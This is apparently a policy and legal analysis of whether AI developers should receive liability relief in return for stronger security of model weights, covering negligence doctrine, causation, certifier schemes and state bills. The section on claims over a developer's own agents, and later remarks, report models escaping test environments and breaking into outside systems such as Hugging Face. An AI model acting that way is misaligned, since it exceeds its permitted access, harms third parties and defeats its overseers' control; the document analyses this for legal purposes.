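Waiving the whole fine also makes an incident slightly cheaper for the developer, which weakens its reason to prevent one. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a government can avoid this by setting the fine for companies that report equal to the fine they would expect if they stayed silent. Here that is 20% of $1 million, or $200,000. The developer then loses nothing by reporting and has the same reason as before to prevent the incident.

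### Evidence from environmental law

The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Audit Policy, introduced in 1995, allows a company that finds and reports its own violation to avoid the punitive part of the fine, though the EPA may still collect whatever money the company saved by breaking the rule. Under the version in force since 2000, the company must report the violation within 21 days of discovering it, normally correct it within 60 days, and take steps to prevent another. It must also come forward before the government or a private plaintiff would have found the violation. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. A company that meets every condition except finding the violation through a systematic review gets a 75% reduction in the punitive part of the fine.

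Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, studied which facilities used the policy. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, or if they had immunity from prosecution for the violations they disclosed. Both enforcement and immunity seem to encourage reporting. But inspections were not random, and regulators may inspect the facilities with the most violations to report, so the effect of enforcement could be smaller than it appears.

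The same researchers found in 2011 that companies that reported their own violations later complied better and polluted less. Regulators also inspected them less often afterward, which was reasonable given these results. But these companies had agreed to police themselves as part of the bargain, and companies willing to do that may already have been improving.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to learn when companies kept such promises. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment, and less likely to if they had poor records. In October, the White House did nearly the reverse. It made an explicit threat while the government still relied heavily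 on outside researchers and the companies themselves to learn of incidents.

Companies may also report mainly minor violations. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared violations that companies reported under the Audit Policy with those the EPA found itself. The self-reported violations were typically minor, and many concerned paperwork. A count of reports from AI developers could be misleading in the same way if developers promptly disclosed harmless incidents and withheld embarrassing ones.

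Environmental inspectors can measure what comes out of a chimney and compare it with a permit. But an incident inside an AI developer may leave evidence only in the developer's own logs, so an AI regulator could be much less likely to discover it unless outsiders can inspect those logs or employees can safely report what they know.

### The effect on security

Most of the benefit of a report goes to other companies. If one AI developer discovers how an intruder reached its model weights and tells other developers within hours, they can fix the same weakness before the intruder targets them. The developer that reports probably gains nothing, and its report can't recover weights the intruder has already copied. The government can use reports to learn which defenses fail most often, if it has enough staff to read them. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA had issued fewer alerts over the previous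 year, which he blamed on cuts to staff and funding.

A developer can receive legal protection for reporting without improving its security, and a careless developer may have more to report than a careful one. The EPA's policy partly solves this problem by requiring companies to correct the violations they disclose. A government could apply the same condition to AI developers, but it would cover only the weaknesses that a developer had found and chosen to reveal.

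The 2015 Act does little harm to victims because it leaves their claims over the breach intact. If Congress also waived liability for the security failure itself in exchange for a report, a developer could neglect its security, have its model weights stolen and escape liability by reporting the theft promptly. But the Act's narrower protection gives a developer little reason to join a demanding security program, because it removes only the legal risk created by the report, a risk the developer can also avoid by not reporting.

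## Whether AI developers face enough liability to want protection

An AI developer gains from joining a demanding security program if the benefits, including lower expected liability, exceed the extra cost. The extra cost includes only the cost of measures the developer would not otherwise take and of any delay they cause to its research. Other benefits could be government contracts, cheaper insurance, a better reputation or an exemption from stricter rules.

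Better security lowers a developer's expected liability even without legal protection, because fewer thefts lead to fewer lawsuits. An offer of protection is therefore worth only the liability that would remain after security improves.

Suppose a foreign state's hackers copy a developer's model weights. A year later, the state uses the model in a cyberattack that disables equipment at several American hospitals and halts a payment network that thousands of clinics depend on. The losses come to $3 billion, of which $500 million is from injured patients and ruined equipment and the rest is lost income. Foreign states are usually immune from suit in American courts, so the victims sue the developer.

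### Whether the developer owes the victims a duty

No American court appears to have decided such a case. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, considers a similar scenario in which the thief is an insider. He concludes that the victims could not sue under products liability, the special rules for defective goods, because those rules cover only products a company has sold or distributed. They could sue for negligence, because the ordinary duty of reasonable care can cover harm that results from someone else's crime.

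The closest precedent he cites is a lawsuit over the death of Robert Stevens, who inhaled anthrax that someone mailed in 2001 to the publisher's office where he worked in Boca Raton, Florida. His widow sued the federal government and Battelle, a private research institute, alleging that the anthrax came from their laboratories and that they had guarded it badly. According to her complaint, samples had been missing from an Army laboratory since 1992. The government replied that it had no duty to protect a stranger from an unknown criminal.

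The Florida Supreme Court sided with the widow on this point. Justice Anstead (2008), in *United States of America vs. Maureen Stevens*, wrote that a laboratory handling such material owes the public reasonable care to prevent its theft and release, and that "as the risk grows greater, so does the duty". The court did not decide whether poor security had caused Stevens's death, and the government settled for $2.5 million in 2011 before a jury could.

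A developer would object that anthrax is deadly by nature, while a model is mostly used for useful work. It could cite a Florida appeals court opinion in which Judge Polen found that a gun distributor owed no duty to the widow of a teacher whom a student had shot. But that distributor had legally sold a gun that worked properly, and no longer controlled it. The developer still holds the weights when the thief copies them, which makes it more like the laboratory.

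Other experts are less sure that a duty exists. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who considers it unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024) advises developers to store models carefully but warns that courts may refuse to hold them liable for enabling other people's crimes. Ramakrishnan also co-wrote a 2024 article with van der Merwe and colleagues that takes a similar view, so the three works are weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

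### Whether the developer was careless

The victims must next show that the developer's security fell short of reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts treat a failure to follow industry practice as strong evidence of negligence. If no developer can keep out a determined state, the defendant can argue that its security was as good as any other developer's. The victims would have a stronger case if they found an ordinary lapse, such as a former employee's account left open.

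Plaintiffs could also argue that a company unable to protect a dangerous model should not have built it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, doubts that negligence law extends that far, because he thinks it covers the precautions a company takes but not its decision to engage in a dangerous activity. He was writing about models that behave unpredictably, but the same reasoning would help a developer whose model was stolen by a thief nobody could have stopped. Ramakrishnan disagrees and cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. He expects juries to have little patience with a developer that says its model's behavior was impossible to prevent. They might be more sympathetic if a foreign spy agency had stolen the model.

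### Whether the theft caused the attack

Causation is the weakest part of the victims' case. They have to prove that better security would have stopped the theft, that the attackers used the stolen model, and that the attack would have failed or done less damage without it. Better security might not have stopped state hackers, who may try another route when they find one closed. The developer would have no record of how the attackers used the model, because they would run it on their own computers. American intelligence agencies may know which model the attackers used, but they could keep the evidence secret. Even without the stolen model, a state with skilled hackers might have managed the attack with a different one.

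Judges sometimes relax the rules of proof when applying them would defeat a whole group of deserving plaintiffs. Ramakrishnan describes a 1998 opinion by Judge Guido Calabresi that let a jury infer causation when an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happened. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain chose not to try to rescue a sailor who had fallen overboard hours earlier. The appeals court awarded full damages although nobody could prove that a search would have saved him.

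These rulings would help the hospital patients argue that better security would have kept the thieves out. They would help much less in proving that the attackers used this developer's model, because nobody in the earlier cases doubted which defendant's conduct was at issue.

If thieves used a stolen model in an attack, their crimes probably would not excuse the developer from liability. Developers have warned publicly that bad actors could misuse their models, so they would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

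### How much the victims could recover

Negligence law seldom compensates strangers for purely financial losses, so the clinics that lost $2.5 billion of income while the payment network was down would recover nothing in most states. Pennsylvania let hospital employees sue their employer for such losses after a data theft, but the employer had collected the data from them, and the developer has no such connection with the clinics. The injured patients and the hospitals with ruined equipment could still claim their $500 million.

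Invented probabilities can illustrate the combined effect of these obstacles. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a theft that leads to an attack like this one. The victims have a 20% chance of showing that the attackers used the stolen model, a 70% chance of persuading the court to recognize a duty, a 40% chance of proving carelessness and a 50% chance of proving that the carelessness let the thieves in. Together, these give the victims a 2.8% chance of winning $500 million, or $14 million on average. The developer's expected liability is 2% of that, or $280,000 a year.

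This method probably understates the victims' chance of winning, because juries usually decide carelessness and causation together, and strong proof of one can make up for weak proof of the other. But even if that chance were ten times higher and the victims could claim the full $3 billion, the developer's expected liability would be only $16.8 million a year.

A catastrophe increases what a company could owe, but the company can't pay more than it has. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer worth $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm. A basic safety regime costing $10 million leaves a 1% risk of the catastrophe, an advanced one costing $50 million leaves 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costing $200 million leaves 0.1%. He argues that negligence law gives the developer a significant incentive to choose the advanced or comprehensive regime, since a jury may then find that it took reasonable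 care.

His figures support this for the advanced regime but not for the comprehensive one. With basic safety, the developer can expect to lose at most 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million. It might spend another $40 million to escape that loss, but not another $190 million, even for full immunity. A developer with resources like Google's could lose the whole $200 billion, and a 1% chance of that is an expected loss of $2 billion. Liability relief could be worth a great deal to it if victims had a good chance of proving their case.

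Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, an article from Tech Policy Press, argues for applying it to advanced AI, and Weil also favors it. Ramakrishnan opposes it, partly because a company that would go bankrupt either way has no reason to make a huge disaster less severe. Courts have been slow to add to the short list of activities strict liability covers. Strict liability would also not help the hospital patients prove which model the attackers had used.

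### Claims over what users do with a model

Developers already face many lawsuits over harm to users and to people whom users have attacked. By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over consumer harm and wrongful death (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). Thirty new ones concerned a school shooting that February in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

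The evidence in these cases is much better than it would be after a theft of weights, because the plaintiffs know which model the user consulted and the developer has the conversations. A California judge ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats in December (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone.

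Early rulings have given AI developers reason to worry about liability but have not settled what they owe. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a suit against Character Technologies and treated its chatbot as a product. The company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and four related ones. According to Courthouse News, another federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide while a similar state case proceeded. That judge accused OpenAI of having "repeatedly misstat[ed] the law" but did not decide whether the company owed the victim a duty.

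Better protection of model weights would not have helped any of these plaintiffs, because a person can use a chatbot through the developer's own website without stealing the weights.

### Claims over a developer's own agents

The breakouts of 2026 exposed developers to a different kind of legal claim. *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's analysis (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), recounts that OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards when the models found a flaw in the only program connecting their test environment to the internet. Two days later, the models broke into Hugging Face, where they carried out about 17,000 actions. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three organizations, two of which had not noticed.

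The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, lets victims sue for damage or loss. Cohen and colleagues think a plaintiff could plausibly argue that a developer was reckless if it switched off a capable model's safeguards and left the model a path to the internet. They cite the 1991 appeal of a man whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers. The court upheld his conviction even though the program caused the damage without further direction from him.

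Their argument has a gap. The provision they rely on covers someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without permission and then recklessly causes damage. A developer that wrongly believed it had contained its model did not intend to access anyone's computer. No court had ruled on the question when they wrote in August. Weil told Bloomberg that an agent's conduct might be criminal by human standards yet leave nobody legally responsible (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

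California law may be less forgiving. In September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under the state's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Since January 2026 another state law has barred defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026) reports that the nonprofit wants the court to order OpenAI to stop its agents from hacking again. A liability cap would not protect a developer from such an order.

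Developers have more to fear from claims over break-ins by their models than from claims over stolen weights, because plaintiffs can use the developers' own logs and public statements to prove which model broke in. The damages have been modest so far, but a model that shut down a hospital could injure people, and the developer could not blame a foreign state.

### Claims by investors and business partners

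Investors might sue a developer that had overstated its security if the theft of a model then lowered its share price. They would have to show only that the company misled them and that they lost money as a result, without tracing any cyberattack to the stolen model. After hackers compromised SolarWinds, a software company, it settled such a claim for $26 million. A Delaware judge dismissed a separate suit accusing its directors of neglecting security, which suggests that misleading statements are riskier for a company than weak oversight.

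Business partners could sue a developer that had promised them a certain level of security. Their claims depend on what each contract covers, and the developer can negotiate a limit on damages in advance. It therefore needs liability protection from the government less for these claims than for claims from strangers, who never agreed to any limit.

### What strong protection of model weights requires

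Much of the discussion of cost starts from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report by the research organization RAND. It describes 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What they can put into one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
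| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states' routine operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Leading states' top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

A developer can approach level 3 with measures that other industries already use. It can keep all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, give fewer employees access to them, screen those employees, and pay outside experts to try to steal the weights.

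To reach the higher levels, a developer would have to physically limit how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights, so that copying such a large file would take far too long. It would also have to train models on networks with no connection to the outside world, and it would need new hardware that runs a model without ever revealing its weights. Nevo and colleagues did not think any company could reach level 5 in 2024, and expected it to take years and help from national security agencies.

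Slower research may cost more than the guards and equipment. Researchers on an isolated network can't freely download software, work from home or move a model to whichever data center has room. If a developer spends $10 billion a year on research and computing, and these restrictions make that work 2% less productive, it loses $200 million a year. The real slowdown could be much smaller or larger. A developer with close competitors could also lose sales if its next model comes out a month late.

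### Where developers stand

The security that leading developers described in 2025 fell short of the two highest levels. That May, Anthropic said it had put more than 100 security controls in place for its newest model, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Under its policy, Anthropic aimed to stop most attackers but did not claim to stop states that specifically target the company.

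In its 2025 safety framework, Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale to recommend security levels from 2 to 4, depending on what a model can do, with level 4 for a model that could automate AI research. The company also warns that one developer's security achieves much less if others do not match it. OpenAI sets its own security criteria in its April 2025 framework.

These are the companies' own accounts, which outsiders can do little to check, but they still affect liability. A court that compares a developer with its competitors will find that none of them claimed in 2025 to be safe from the most capable states, so it may not expect more of the defendant. Negligence law therefore gives a developer some reason to keep up with its competitors but much less reason to move to level 4 or 5. But if a developer fails to meet a standard it has published, the victims' lawyers can use the document against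 it.

### The protection that developers would value

A developer that thinks only about expected costs would not accept level 4 or 5 security in return for protection from lawsuits over stolen weights, because the protection might save it a few million dollars a year and the security could cost hundreds of millions. A cautious board might pay more than the expected saving to remove even a small chance of bankruptcy, particularly if insurers refused to cover that risk. The protection would also be worth more if a court applied the anthrax decision to model weights, or if Congress passed any of the bills that would make developers liable for more kinds of harm.

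Developers have a stronger reason to want protection from claims over harms involving chatbots and their users, because there are many such claims and some have already led to settlements. But if a government offered that protection in return for better security for model weights, the families of shooting victims would lose their claims in exchange for security that does not prevent shootings.

Liability claims over a developer's own agents fit a security program better. An isolated network that blocks thieves may also stop a model from escaping, and OpenAI's agents escaped through a single link to the outside. A program that covered both theft and escapes could therefore offer liability relief that a developer would value, in return for measures that protect the people whose claims it limits. It would need separate rules for testing, because Anthropic's models escaped through a misconfiguration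 that strong security for stored weights would not have corrected.

Most of the money for level 4 or 5 security would still have to come from sources other than liability protection, possibly including government contracts. Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI has installed its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory that now runs on a classified network. An agency that buys such services can require stronger security in the contract and include the cost in the price. The developer would receive that money whether or not anyone sued.

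## Offers of liability relief to AI developers

Since 2025, lawmakers and researchers have proposed several ways to give AI developers liability protection in return for safety measures or disclosure. None of these proposals was mainly about protecting model weights, and no legislature appears to have enacted one with its liability protection intact.

### Dean Ball's private certifiers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean Ball, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan. A legislature would create a commission to license private organizations, which would set safety and security standards and certify the developers that met them. Joining would be optional. Each certifier would audit its developers once a year and could withdraw liability protection from any that broke its rules. The plan draws on a paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder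 of Anthropic, about "regulatory markets," in which private regulators compete for customers.

In return, a certified developer would not be liable in tort for harm other people caused by misusing its models. The families suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting would probably lose their negligence claims under such a rule. A developer would lose the protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it would still have to obey consumer protection and civil rights laws.

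Ball would also leave developers liable for what their own models do during testing. He wrote that few people would dispute that OpenAI should face liability if one of its models escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers. The following year, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face.

It is unclear whether the plan would protect developers from claims over misuse of stolen model weights. Ball sometimes describes the protected claims as those over misuse by customers, which would exclude misuse by a thief. But his outline covers misuse "by others", which could include a foreign state that attacks hospitals with a stolen model.

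If certifiers compete, developers could choose the most lenient one. To deter this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's license, which would end protection for every developer it had certified, including those that had done nothing wrong. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax. But the commission might hesitate to revoke a license, since doing so might immediately expose several of the largest AI companies to lawsuits. Ball calls the power a blunt instrument and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct.

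Certifiers would also need people who understand frontier models, and many of those people have worked for the developers or own shares in them. Ball suggests making staff sell those shares, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards and limiting the proportion of staff who come from industry.

Ball also offers weaker versions of the relief. The full protection could apply only to harm below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage or a certain number of deaths. Above the threshold, the developer would get a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care, or no protection. Alternatively, a certified developer could get only a presumption, which would apply to all tort claims. Ball concedes that some developers might then decline to join.

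The plan sets no minimum level of security, because Ball deliberately leaves the standards to the certifiers. He lists seven safeguards that an oversight system might encourage, such as monitoring for illicit requests and letting the government test models before release. He does not present the list as complete, but none of the seven concerns protecting model weights.

Competition would make it hard for a single certifier to require strong security for model weights. Suppose that relief from claims over misuse is worth $100 million a year to a developer. One certifier requires better monitoring of users, at $20 million a year, and another also requires level 4 security for model weights, at $200 million. The developer would choose the first. The second could compete only if the commission required every certifier to demand the same security, but even then the developer would stay out of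 the program, because joining would cost more than the relief is worth.

### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

California considered a similar plan in SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney. Fathom, an organization where Ball was a fellow, sponsored it. The bill was originally about how long occupational therapists must keep their records, but by late March 2025 its text concerned AI.

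That version would have let the state attorney general approve private certifiers for three years at a time. Each certifier would have needed a plan for reducing serious risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and "exfiltration", the unauthorized removal of a model from its developer's systems. A developer whose model was certified when the harm occurred would have had an affirmative defense to claims for personal injury or property damage. Pillsbury, the law firm that had handled FireEye's SAFETY Act application, called this a "certification shield", while the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), a staff analysis, called it "civil immunity".

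The defense was broader than Ball's because it did not depend on a user having misused the model, so it might have covered both escaped and stolen models. But the certificate applied to a model or an application rather than to the company, and a thief who copies the weights can remove the safeguards that the certifier tested. Patients injured when someone used a stolen model to attack a hospital could have lost their claims because the model had been safe while the developer still controlled it. The plan that the certifier submitted to the attorney general would largely have determined whether it also examined the developer's security against theft.

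The Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a May 1 version of the bill that replaced the defense with a weaker protection, a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. Injured patients could have overcome that presumption by proving that the developer had been careless. By January 2026, the bill no longer included any liability relief.

At that point the bill had few supporters. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom and 21 individuals in support. The opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent plaintiffs. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives". This is some evidence that companies noticed the lack of liability protection, but TechNet also objected to a separate California framework and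 the uncertainty it would create, so it might have opposed the bill anyway.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the rules for designating "independent verification organizations". These organizations may charge developers market rates but may not accept payment that depends on the result of an assessment.

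Under the text of *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), no developer has to hire a verifier. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could probably have shown such an audit to a jury without the new law. The law does not require a verifier to examine how a developer guards its model weights, although a verifier's own cybersecurity lapses can count against its designation.

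OpenAI supported the final version and a companion law that creates a registry of AI auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). It did so even though the liability shield had been removed. But because the scheme is optional, OpenAI's support does not commit it to using a verifier or following any particular security standard.

### Relief in return for disclosure

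Two other bills would have required much less. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It concerns professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, who use AI to serve clients. If a doctor relied on an AI system's faulty answer and a patient was harmed, the patient could sue the doctor but generally not the developer.

To qualify, the developer would have to publish documents describing how the model works, what it is meant to do and where it is known to fail, and keep them up to date. Reckless or fraudulent developers would get no protection. Offering relief in exchange for disclosure is sensible for the bill's purpose, since a doctor who knows a model's weaknesses can check its answers. But the developer would not have to take any security measures, and the relief would not cover an attack by someone who had stolen the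 model. The bill appears never to have left committee.

Illinois's SB 3444, from 2026, would have shielded developers from claims over much larger "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The shield would have applied only if the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill (Wright, 2026, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*).

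Illinois's SB 3444 would have protected developers only when the harm was very large, which is when Ball would consider removing protection. Under the bill, a careless developer might have owed nothing if its model seriously injured 100 people, but would have owed compensation if the model injured 99.

Such a rule weakens the incentive to prevent disasters in particular. Suppose a $5 million-a-year precaution would lower the yearly chance of a $2 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. If victims could prove their case and the developer could pay, the precaution would cut the developer's expected liability by $20 million a year, so the developer would buy it. Under SB 3444, the precaution would not reduce that liability unless skipping it was reckless. The developer might still buy it to protect its reputation, or because its managers don't want to cause a disaster.

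Supporters of SB 3444 could reply that the SAFETY Act also gives its strongest protection against mass-casualty events, which private insurers find hardest to cover. But under the SAFETY Act, DHS examines a technology before approving it and requires the seller to carry insurance. SB 3444 would have replaced that examination with the developer's own reports, which could be accurate even if its security was mediocre.

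The bill, which would have rewarded companies for reporting on themselves, does not appear to have passed. In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed a different law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires major frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

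| Proposal | What the developer must do | Who checks | Relief | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's plan (2025) | Meet a private certifier's safety and security standards | Certifier, yearly, under a public commission | No tort liability for misuse by others | Not enacted |
| SB 813, March 2025 version | Get a model certified | Private certifier approved by the attorney general | Affirmative defense to injury and property claims | Replaced by later versions |
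| SB 813 as enacted | Nothing; assessments are optional | Independent verification organization | None; an audit counts as evidence | Law, effective January 2027 |
| RISE Act (2025) | Publish and update documents about the model | No advance check | Protection from claims when professionals use the model | Apparently still in committee |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Publish safety reports | No advance check | Protection from claims over very large harms | Apparently not passed |

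Only Ball's plan and the early versions of SB 813 would have required an outsider to examine a developer before it received protection. Either could have supported a serious security standard if the commission or the attorney general had insisted on one. The two disclosure bills required only paperwork, though a published report has some force because victims and investors can sue a company that lies in it.

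### What developers asked for in September 2026

The federal argument over liability reached a critical point in September 2026, after the summer's breakouts. On September 9, OpenAI called on Congress to adopt mandatory national safety rules. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the proposed requirements: testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and pre-release model evaluations.

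Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the leading developers to slow down together and agree on safety standards while Congress caught up. He asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Wright's account makes clear that he was asking for relief from antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree on. The waiver would have protected Anthropic if someone accused it of colluding with OpenAI, but it would not have affected a lawsuit by the victim of an AI-powered attack.

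Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the developers' position differently. At a House hearing on September 15, Representative Juan Vargas asked him what the administration was doing about AI safety. Bessent answered that the government should not give the labs "a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). He said the best guarantee of safety was for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate", and he urged members of both houses not to consider a waiver.

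Bessent's description fits OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill that spring, but not Amodei's request that weekend, which was for an antitrust waiver. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of that request. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company did not currently think such a waiver was necessary, since it had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks.

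Bessent repeated his refusal on CNBC the following week. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him as saying that the labs had warned of a 10% chance of destroying the world and then asked for a "liability shield". He called this "good business for them, bad business for the American people". He also said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in and that the labs could slow down whenever they wanted.

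Only Congress or the states could grant the kind of exemption Bessent was refusing, so his statements did not decide whether developers would get one. They showed that a senior member of the administration would oppose a bill protecting developers from lawsuits. The White House recommendation in November about companies that report incidents does not contradict him, because it concerned only penalties from agencies.

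### The accord that developers signed without relief

On September 29, two weeks after Bessent's testimony, leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. They came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight in the two-page document:

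- controls on a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, including measures to keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, which is close to what Amodei had wanted the government to permit.

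Compliance with the accord is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). He suggested that about ten people would oversee it. The accord left open the possibility that its steps would later become law. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized its terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism.

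None of these accounts mentions liability relief, and the accord apparently gave none. It may even have slightly increased the companies' legal exposure, because a plaintiff could cite it as evidence of what the industry considers reasonable care.

The accord shows that leading developers will accept some outside checking without legal protection, which is evidence against the view that they need liability relief before they will join any program. But the accord required little that would slow their research. Its terms, as Mascellino describes them, cover what models can do and how they behave, and do not mention protecting weights from theft. Hiring an auditor also costs a small fraction of what an isolated training network costs.

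The companies had other reasons to sign. The president had invited them to the White House at a time when the public was alarmed, and signing may have helped them avoid stricter rules. A developer that refused would have stood out among its competitors. Those pressures could also bring developers into a demanding security program. But the companies made their promise under pressure and it required little of them, so it is weak evidence of how much developers would spend on security without compensation.

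CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed mandatory third-party safety reviews under the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representative Lori Trahan that had not become law by early December. A rule that binds every developer is easier for each to accept, since none falls behind its competitors by complying.

### The case for relief

Ball mainly argues that AI is a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. People who lose money to telephone fraud can't recover it from the phone company. A power company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not if a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. He thinks law and regulation deal with such misuse better than lawsuits against the supplier.

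The comparison is weaker for a chatbot because the model writes half of the conversation, while a phone company only carries what other people say. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and can watch for users who keep making them, as Ball recommends. Ball also acknowledges that governments heavily regulate many of these older industries, so their protection comes partly in exchange for accepting that regulation.

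Ball also worries that developers could become liable for nearly everything people do with their models. Courts ask whether a harm was foreseeable, and almost any human act is a foreseeable use of a machine that can think. He imagines a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence, and doubts that the seller of the water should pay for everything the drinkers do. But foreseeability is only one element of negligence. The seller would have to pay only if the harm would have been prevented by reasonable care, such as refusing to serve a customer who had just announced a plan to kill someone.

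His practical objections are stronger. Victims tend to sue whichever company has the most money. He gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built partly on an Anthropic model. Someone harmed by the agent would find Anthropic the easiest company to sue, even if the startup had caused the problem. Judges and juries with no expertise would write the first standards for AI, in whatever order the cases happened to arrive. One bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China.

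About half the money in lawsuits also goes to legal and other costs, whereas Ball notes that the federal vaccine injury program delivers about 85% to victims. That comparison supports a compensation fund more than a safe harbor, because the vaccine program pays people who give up the right to sue, while Ball's outline provides no fund for the people whose claims it would end.

### The case for more liability

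Bessent makes the simplest argument against liability relief, which is that a company that must pay for harm will try to prevent it. This incentive works reasonably well when a chatbot encourages a violent user, because the victims can identify the developer and it can afford to pay. It works badly for stolen weights, because the victims would struggle to prove which model the attackers used. It works worst in Bessent's own example of extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. He may also underestimate how hard it is for one developer to slow down while its competitors continue.

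Several proposals would make it easier to sue developers. California's legislature passed an early one, SB 1047, in 2024. Ball describes it as relying on negligence law to address harm from misuse. Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it applied strict standards based on a model's size without enough attention to whether the model was used in a risky setting.

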